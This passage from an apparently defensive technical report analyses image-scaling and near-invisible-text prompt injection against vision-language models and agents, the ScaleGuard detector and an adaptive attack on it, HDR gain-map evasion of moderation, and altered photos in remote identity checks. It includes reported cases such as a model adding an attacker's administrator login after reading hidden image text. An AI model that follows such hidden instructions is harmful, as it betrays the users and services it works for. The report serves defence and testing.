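| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 67% |
| JPEG compression, then area resizing | 69% |
| Blurring | 67% |
| Random masking, majority of five copies | 68% |

Area resizing can't help here because, as with hybrid images, the averages of whole blocks carry the message.

As a simplified example, suppose a textured scene has pixels that vary by about 60 brightness levels around their average, and the blocks forming a letter are on average 20 levels darker than the blocks around them. At full size, the letter is hard to make out because its contrast is only a third of the variation in the texture. If the pixels vary independently, averaging 64 of them reduces the variation by a factor of 8, to 7.5 levels. The 20-level difference does not change and is now almost three times the variation, so the letter stands out.

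With 16 pixels per block, the contrast is only about 1.3 times the variation, and with two pixels per block it is about half the variation. This fits the steep drop between the 64-pixel and 336-pixel copies. In real textures, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so averaging removes less of the variation than in the example.

The other treatments fail for related reasons. JPEG compression mostly discards fine detail and keeps broad areas of light and dark. Blurring is itself a kind of averaging. A stroke one pixel wide in the 64-pixel copy is 8 pixels wide in the original, so a 3 by 3 median filter is too small to erase it.

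The test covers one small model and images not adapted to the treatments. The conclusion about averaging should still hold for other models, because it depends on which content reaches the model rather than how the model interprets it.

### ScaleGuard: comparing what a model reads at several sizes

Zhao and colleagues' defence, ScaleGuard, compares the text a model reads in the 512-pixel image with the text it reads in nine smaller copies, made by applying three resizing methods at each of 256, 128 and 64 pixels. It rejects the file if words missing from the large image appear consistently in the small copies. This is a reasonable warning sign, because ordinary writing becomes harder to read as a picture shrinks.

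The researchers set ScaleGuard's thresholds on 30 attack images and 30 matching clean ones, allowing at most 5% false alarms, and then tested the detector on different images. In a second test, the attacker had access to the finished detector, collected eight images that got past it, and used them to retrain the image generator once.

| | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack images tested | 70 | 40 |
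| Successful without ScaleGuard | 43 (61.4%) | 17 (42.5%) |
| Successful with ScaleGuard | 17 (24.3%) | 6 (15.0%) |
| Attack images rejected | 28 | 11 |
| Clean images rejected | 0 of 70 | 0 of 40 |

ScaleGuard let through about 40% of the working attacks in the ordinary test and about 35% in the adaptive one. Adapting didn't help the attacker get past the detector, and the adapted images also succeeded less often when there was no defence. Perhaps trying to evade ScaleGuard made the text harder to read, but the adaptive test also used different scenes, which may explain part of the difference.

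The samples are small, and six successes out of 17 are compatible with a true rate between about 14% and 62%. A single round of retraining is also a mild test, since a patient attacker could run many rounds. The randomised resizing defence described earlier looked strong until researchers designed an attack specifically for it.

The results also depend on the judge. The main judge gave credit for partly recovered instructions. When Zhao and colleagues required an exact match, the ordinary attack succeeded on only 15.7% of images without ScaleGuard and 5.7% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded on 17.5% (seven images) and 7.5% (three images), too few to rule out chance. ScaleGuard helped under both judges, but without it, the ordinary attack's success rate was about four times as high under the main judge as under exact matching.

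The test produced no false alarms on 70 clean images, but the true rate could still be about 4%, or 400 wrongly rejected files in every 10,000 clean uploads. The clean images matched the attack scenes, so the result is weak evidence of how the check would handle the receipts, screenshots and posters that people send to assistants. Each check also requires ten readings by a model, and the researchers did not report how long this takes. Running the check is easier to justify for a file from a stranger than for every picture in a private photo library.

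ScaleGuard ignores any text it can already read in the large image. It therefore lets through instructions in plain sight and those in lettering too faint for a person to read but clear to the model.

### Near-invisible text

Faint lettering is an example of the noticing gap. In July 2026, DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells AI security products, described an attack of this kind called InkJect. The company hid instructions in images, for instance as white text on white, and put the images in a public code repository. When a developer asked a model to add a simple information page based on that repository, the model also added a member login system with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker access to the site.

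DeepKeep lists GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as vulnerable. It reports that success varied between models, but its announcement gives no rates. Skewing the letters was enough to stop text-extraction scanners from reading them, while the models still could. An operator therefore can't assume that a text scanner will find everything the model can read.

Blending written instructions into an image's background hides them from people but also makes them harder for the model to follow. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that its instructions worked in 64% of tests at a contrast setting of +20, 52% at +15 and 18% at 0.

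People already use hidden text outside the laboratory. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* describes a motion filed in a Connecticut lawsuit in July 2026 that contained instructions to AI models in three-point white type. The plaintiff was sanctioned for it. The article also cites a study of 196,682 résumés, roughly 1% of which contained hidden instructions. These cases involve documents, not images, but they also rely on text that models read and people overlook. Hiding faint text doesn't require knowing a model's resizer or input size, so it probably appeals more to ordinary cheats than an image-scaling attack does.

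### Limits on size, previews and confirmation

Trail of Bits' first recommendation is to limit image dimensions instead of shrinking images, and commercial services now partly support this. By default, OpenAI rejects images that need more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and developers can set Claude's API to return an error for an oversized image.

Rejecting large pictures lowers accuracy where users have legitimate reasons to send them. On Vohra and Xu's 601 questions about small details in photographs, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 50.7% correctly when it received the original files, with rejected photos counted as wrong. It answered 83.7% correctly when software first cut each photo into up to nine tiles. Tiling also helps security, because tiles need less shrinking or none. But the method also sends a shrunken overview of the photo, which needs a resizer that averages every pixel.

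A user who sees a preview of the image the model will receive can spot a hidden instruction and stop before sending the file. This also works for text that is readable only at certain sizes, provided the preview is the same size as the model's copy.

Previews can also reveal missing detail, because a user who compares the preview with the original may notice that a mark has disappeared. Cakiroglu and colleagues analysed 20 resizing configurations and, for 17 of them, could construct pairs of images that look different to a person but reach the model as identical arrays. Area resizing does not prevent this, because it averages neighbouring pixels and some differences between them cancel out.

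Nobody appears to have measured how often users notice a hidden instruction in a preview. A glance may be enough for a 64-pixel preview, but one 2,212 pixels wide could have a line of small print in one corner, and the user would have to enlarge the preview and search it. The model may be able to read print that small, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 read half of the test codes whose capital letters were only about 4 pixels high on a small image.

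An agent may also look at an image more than once. In Vohra and Xu's two-step zoom, the model names the region it needs and then receives a higher-resolution crop of it. Tiling produces up to ten pictures per photograph. A preview made at upload would miss the later views, so the software would have to save each one. The saved views would be more useful to an investigator than to a user waiting for an answer.

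Previewing the model's view does not reveal faint text, which is just as faint there. A preview also helps only if someone looks at it. In DeepKeep's example, the model fetched the image from a repository itself, so there was no upload and no obvious point at which to show the developer a preview.

In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the user never saw the hidden text, but a confirmation request stating that the assistant was about to send calendar entries to an unfamiliar address would probably have exposed the attack. Trail of Bits is right to treat asking before acting as the stronger protection, because it works however the instruction reached the model, including through emails, web pages and documents that don't depend on image resizing.

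However, confirmation protects users only if the settings enforce it. The Zapier configuration switched it off by default, and Gemini CLI's auto-approve mode bypassed the user's own list of tools until 2026. People who have to approve dozens of harmless steps are also likely to stop reading the prompts. It makes sense to reserve confirmation for actions that send data out, spend money, delete something or change access rights, and to show the recipient and the content as well as the tool's name.

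In DeepKeep's website example, a confirmation prompt might not have stopped the attack. The developer had asked the model to write code, and the harmful login system was also code, so a question such as "Allow changes to these files?" would have seemed normal. Catching it would have required a review of the changes or a rule that new administrator accounts need separate approval.

Many uses of vision-language models involve no action for a user to confirm. When a model screens résumés or checks whether an upload breaks a website's rules, the harm comes from its answer. Operators of these systems have to control the image before it reaches the model by limiting its size, using a shrinking method that averages over every pixel, and comparing views at different sizes when the stakes justify the extra computation.

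## Remote identity checks: evidence, standards and gaps

In a remote identity check, someone uses a phone or computer to prove to a bank, employer or public office who they are. The harm again comes from the model's answer, but here a person often checks some of the same pictures. According to the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), software usually validates a passport, identity card or driving licence, then compares it with a live sample of the applicant's face, commonly a photo or short video.

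### Where the pictures shrink

The table follows one applicant through a typical check. Services differ, and few publish their settings.

| Step | What happens | Where software may shrink the picture | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document photo | The applicant photographs or uploads the document | In the app before sending, or on the server on arrival | The applicant sees the original |
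| Selfie or video | The app checks that a face is present and upright | Before each of these checks | The applicant sees the camera preview |
| Liveness test | Software looks for signs of a real person instead of a photo, mask or replay | Before the liveness model | Usually nobody looks |
| Face matching | Software finds the face in both pictures, straightens it and scores the similarity | Before the matching model | Usually nobody looks |
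| Human review | A person examines cases with doubtful scores | In the reviewer's own software | The uploaded files or smaller copies |
| Audit | An investigator reopens the case later | When the service archives the files | Whatever the service kept |

According to Trend Micro's *AI vs AI*, some providers check for a face at 128 by 128 pixels and for its orientation at 224 by 224. If the software shrinks a selfie from 3,000 pixels wide to 128, a ratio of about 23, a bilinear resizer with a fixed kernel reads less than 1% of the pixels. But these steps only find a face, and the matcher decides whether two faces belong to the same person, so an image that appears only at these steps would help an impostor little.

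The ratio at the matcher is lower. A passport portrait is about 35 millimetres wide on a page 125 millimetres wide. If the page fills a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, the portrait is about 1,120 pixels wide and the face perhaps 750. Many face-recognition models take input 112 pixels wide, which gives a ratio of about 7. In Quiring and colleagues' study, people missed most hidden images once the ratio exceeded 5. With a 224-pixel matcher, the ratio would be about 3, and a reviewer would have a much better chance of noticing a hidden image.

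Straightening the face also makes an attack harder. The software rotates and crops the picture based on where it finds the eyes, so the pixels it reads depend on that estimate, and a small error turns the hidden face into scattered specks. This protects less well than a random crop because the same file gives the same result every time. Trend Micro also points out that when a provider's models run on the user's device, researchers and hackers can study how they work.

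As with training images, none of this helps if the service first shrinks every upload to one fixed size with a resizer that skips pixels, because the straightening then works on a copy that already shows the hidden face.

Passport photos are processed before they are stored on the chip, and *Deep Face Representations for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2020) imitates two common routes. Digital photos are shrunk to half their size and compressed with JPEG2000. Paper photos are scanned at 300 dots per inch and filtered for dust and scratches before compression. Printing and scanning should destroy an image-scaling attack, because the scanner's grid doesn't line up with the original pixels. The digital route is less certain to do so. Halving leaves little room to hide a picture, but an attacker who knows that it always happens can allow for it. Compression may do more damage to the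 attack, though nobody appears to have tested this on altered passport photos.

### When the reviewer approves one face and the matcher stores another

The danger is greatest at enrolment, when a service accepts the photo it will compare with later selfies. An impostor could submit an altered photo of a real employee. The reviewer would see the employee and approve it, but the matcher would store the impostor's face under the employee's name. The impostor could then log in with their own face, and a liveness test would not stop them because a live person is in front of the camera.

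TechTalks' *Image-scaling attacks highlight dangers of adversarial machine learning* describes a variant in which a company trains its own model to control access to a building. A malicious employee slips altered staff photos into the training data, with an outsider's face hidden in them. The engineers test the system on authorised staff and a few random faces, and it passes. They would discover the problem only if they tested it on the outsider. In Kim and colleagues' version, the trigger is a pair of black-framed glasses, which would be unlikely to attract attention at a door.

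A check that includes both a document and a selfie is harder to fool. The photo in an altered passport scan may look like the rightful owner to a reviewer, but the reviewer can notice that the selfie shows someone else. This only helps if someone compares the two pictures. That may not happen if one office approves the enrolment photo and another handles logins, or if a high similarity score lets the application skip human review. An altered image that works well produces a high score, so a procedure that sends only doubtful cases to human reviewers would tend to miss it.

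An altered image helps an attacker less at login, because someone who can submit any file could send an unaltered photo of the account holder. The alteration would mainly mislead an auditor who later opens the log.

*MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a case study from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Testers at iProov, a face-verification company, used face-swap tools and virtual camera software to feed fake video into a mobile identity check, and passed its liveness test in a test environment. This is an injection attack, in which false data replaces what the camera recorded. Unlike an image that looks different to people and models, this video would show a reviewer the same forgery that the model received, so better forgery detection could help both.

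The same is true of morphs, photos that blend two people's faces so that either person can match. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, advises organisations worried about morphs to use both detection software and staff trained to compare faces and documents. This training would do little against an image-scaling attack, since the cover image can be a genuine photo of the right person.

### Tests and incidents

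There appears to be no published test of an image-scaling attack on an identity-check service, and no public report of criminals using such an attack. TU Braunschweig (2020), where Quiring and colleagues worked, announced their defence on 13 August 2020, and Konrad Rieck said then that nobody had yet reported an attack. The risk to identity checks is therefore inferred mainly from the 2019 tests of general image-labelling services. *Scaling camouflage*, a follow-up by the same researchers, covered three local image classifiers, two commercial services and an object detector, but neither study tested face matchers.

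The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence of safety, because an archive may not reveal an attack. If the service keeps only the original file, an auditor sees the right face, while the shrunken copy alone shows the wrong face but not why a reviewer approved it. Still, it is plausible that few criminals have bothered with image scaling, because they have simpler options, such as face swaps, that don't depend on knowing the service's resizer.

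The closest test on faces is Xia and Chen's transparency trick, which led Amazon's recognition service to name Barack Obama where people saw Joe Biden. The trick is limited to grey areas, but this may matter less for faces, since Xia and Chen note that face recognition often uses greyscale images. The service was identifying a famous face, which is a different task from comparing an applicant with a document. Amazon was also among the companies that responded to Xia and Chen about addressing the problem, so the result may not hold in 2026.

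A newer technique, described in *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, November 2026), works in full colour rather than only in grey. It exploits the format that many phones use for high dynamic range (HDR) photos, and the result is a standard JPEG file. Such a file contains an ordinary picture and a gain map, which tells an HDR screen how much to brighten or darken each pixel. Software that doesn't support HDR reads only the ordinary picture, but a deliberately chosen gain map can make an HDR screen show a completely different one.

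Shen and colleagues tested six commercial moderation services, including one from Amazon, and nine vision-language models, all of which read the ordinary picture in a file rather than the HDR version. Each flagged all 100 sexual images when it received the HDR picture directly, but none when it received the altered file. The first result was expected for the services, because the researchers had chosen images that all six could detect. Ten people compared 20 altered images with the originals on HDR devices and noticed no difference, but the group was so small that this result is compatible with about a quarter of people noticing.

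The research on HDR gain maps did not test identity checks, but it implies that a reviewer with an HDR screen could see the account holder while the matcher compares someone else. The trick fails if the reviewer's screen or software doesn't support HDR, or if the service removes the gain map when it receives the image.

Shen and colleagues also gave such files to five AI agents that had to choose suitable images or act on information in them. Three of the agents rechecked image details, but this generally didn't help because they examined the ordinary picture again. In two cases, one of these three inspected the gain map because the file was unusually large, and found the hidden content.

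The detector compares the two versions region by region and flags the file if any region differs too much in structure or colour. It caught all 600 altered images and wrongly flagged one of 134 photos from eight phone models. When attackers who knew about the detector altered single characters in an image, one of 100 attempts evaded it. At the measured false-alarm rate, a service that handles 10,000 HDR photos a day would wrongly flag about 75, but the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 400. An identity service can avoid the problem by discarding the gain map and giving the reviewer and the matcher the same ordinary picture.

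### Live capture and free upload

If a service accepts any file, the sender controls its dimensions, format, transparency, gain map and orientation tag. An app that takes the picture itself can set all of these and shrink the picture with an averaging resizer before sending it. A photograph of a real face taken this way won't contain a hidden image, because light from a real scene won't form the pixel pattern needed to hide one. A printed altered image held up to the camera should fail too, since the camera's pixels won't line up with the printed ones.

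This protection holds only if nobody tampers with the image between the sensor and the app. Phone cameras record raw data, typically one colour value per pixel, and then process it into a colour picture. In *Adversarial RAW* (2022), Li and Chen tested whether an image-scaling attack could begin before this processing. They altered 86 raw files from one Canon camera so that each finished photograph would become a different picture when shrunk. At their stronger settings, the shrunk picture always received the hidden image's label. The attack also worked when they had to approximate the effect of the processing because they could not calculate it directly. In a test with 50 files for each of three hidden images, Baidu's animal classifier was wrong every time.

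The study doesn't show that these images would have fooled a reviewer. Li and Chen calculated visibility instead of asking people, and accepted a mean squared difference of up to 0.025. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as their method suggests, that allows a typical difference of about 40 of the 255 brightness levels, well above Quiring and colleagues' limit for a strong match. They also tested no faces, and they altered the images on a computer after capture, not inside a camera.

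Median and averaging filters reduced the attack's success to zero, but the classifier still failed to recognise some of the repaired pictures. In an identity check, such a picture might match no one. If the service then sends the case to a reviewer who sees only the cover image, the reviewer may approve it and undo the filter's benefit.

Requiring users to take a picture in a camera app is therefore safer than letting them upload any file, if the service can also verify that the picture came from the camera. iProov's testers showed how software can supply the picture in place of the camera. A service usually has less control over the device through a web browser than through its own app.

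### What the rules require

In the United States, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) cover identity proofing, the process of establishing that applicants are who they claim to be. Several of the provisions in NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* are relevant to altered images:

- Services must document the technologies they use to validate and verify evidence, and their policy for telling client organisations about changes such as a new biometric algorithm.
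- Where a staff member attends the check, the service must train that person to recognise signs of fraud and provide a tool for flagging suspicious cases.
- Services should arrange independent tests of their fraud controls from time to time, for example by having a team play the attacker.
- If an applicant fails an automated fraud check in an unattended process and the service offers a trusted referee (someone who handles exceptions), the referee must receive a summary of the failures.

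NIST's countermeasures against injected video and images include authenticating the biometric sensor, protecting the connection between device and server, and analysing incoming files for signs of forgery or modification. An image-scaling detector would be one way to analyse the files, but NIST does not specify a method. None of these provisions requires a reviewer to see the picture that the matcher compared, though the referee's summary would be a natural place to include it.

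*Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the newest edition of CEN/TS 18099, is a specification from the European standards body CEN for testing defences against injection attacks. It covers "type 2" attacks, which change the data after the camera has captured it. It excludes masks and photos held up to the camera, which other standards cover, and forged samples that a system rejects for poor quality.

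ISO/IEC's draft *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), which is based on the first edition, defines the attack as replacing the captured sample with another before the software extracts facial features. The replacement can be a sample edited to impersonate a victim. An altered image inserted between camera and matcher seems to fit this definition. An altered photo sent through an ordinary upload form fits less clearly, because the sender replaces nothing that a camera captured for the service, even though free upload gives the sender the most control.

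Both documents cover whether the system detects the attack, but their stated scope does not include whether the reviewer and the matcher received the same picture.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, focuses its study of remote identity proofing on attempts to fool the system with a photo, a replayed video, a 3D mask or a deepfake. A reviewer can in principle see the forgery in all four cases. National schemes, such as France's PVID and Germany's TR-03147, may have more detailed rules on what reviewers see.

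### How a laboratory could test for the gap

Certification against these specifications already involves independent laboratories. iProov (2025) reports that Ingenium Biometrics, an accredited laboratory, finished testing iProov's product against CEN/TS 18099 in September 2025. CEN (2026) has since published a broader specification for evaluating biometric products, CEN/TS 18212-1. Laboratories could add a test for mismatched views to these evaluations.

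1. **Trace the picture.** The vendor gives the laboratory, in confidence, a list of every step that decodes, turns, crops or shrinks an image. For each test case the system exports the reviewer's picture, the matcher's input and the archived copy. This avoids having to guess the settings from outside.
2. **Start with ordinary files.** The laboratory sends photos with orientation tags, transparency and gain maps, in various sizes and formats. The three exported pictures should show the same face, the same way up.
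3. **Send altered images.** The set should include whole-face replacements at several scaling ratios, and pairs of people who look alike, since similar pictures are the easiest to hide in each other. The laboratory should submit them both through the upload form and between the camera and the app.
4. **Test the reviewers.** Half of them use the normal screen, and the other half also see the matcher's input. Most of the cases should be genuine, so that the test also measures false alarms.
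5. **Repeat with knowledge of the defence.** The laboratory redesigns its images around whatever stopped the earlier ones.

If none of 300 altered images gets through, the true success rate for that kind of image is probably below 1%. The laboratory would need a separate set for each important combination of file type and route, because a pass for JPEG uploads is weak evidence about PNG uploads. The reviewer test could be smaller if the two screens differ as much as expected. For example, 20 reviewers in each group would be enough to show the difference if reviewers catch one altered image in ten on the normal screen and eight in ten on the other.

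Part of the test could continue after certification. The service could save the matcher's input for each check, rerun the resizing steps on the archived original from time to time, and confirm that the result is identical to the saved input. A mismatch could come from a software update or a missing file as well as from tampering, but any of these would make an audit unreliable.

Storage would be a minor problem, since two colour faces of 112 by 112 pixels take up about 75 kilobytes without compression, or 75 gigabytes for a million checks. Privacy is a bigger problem because the images are biometric data. NIST requires services to have a policy for keeping and deleting biometric data, and to assess the privacy risks of each anti-fraud measure before introducing it. A service could delete the matcher's input and the original on the same schedule, so that an auditor never has one without the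 other.
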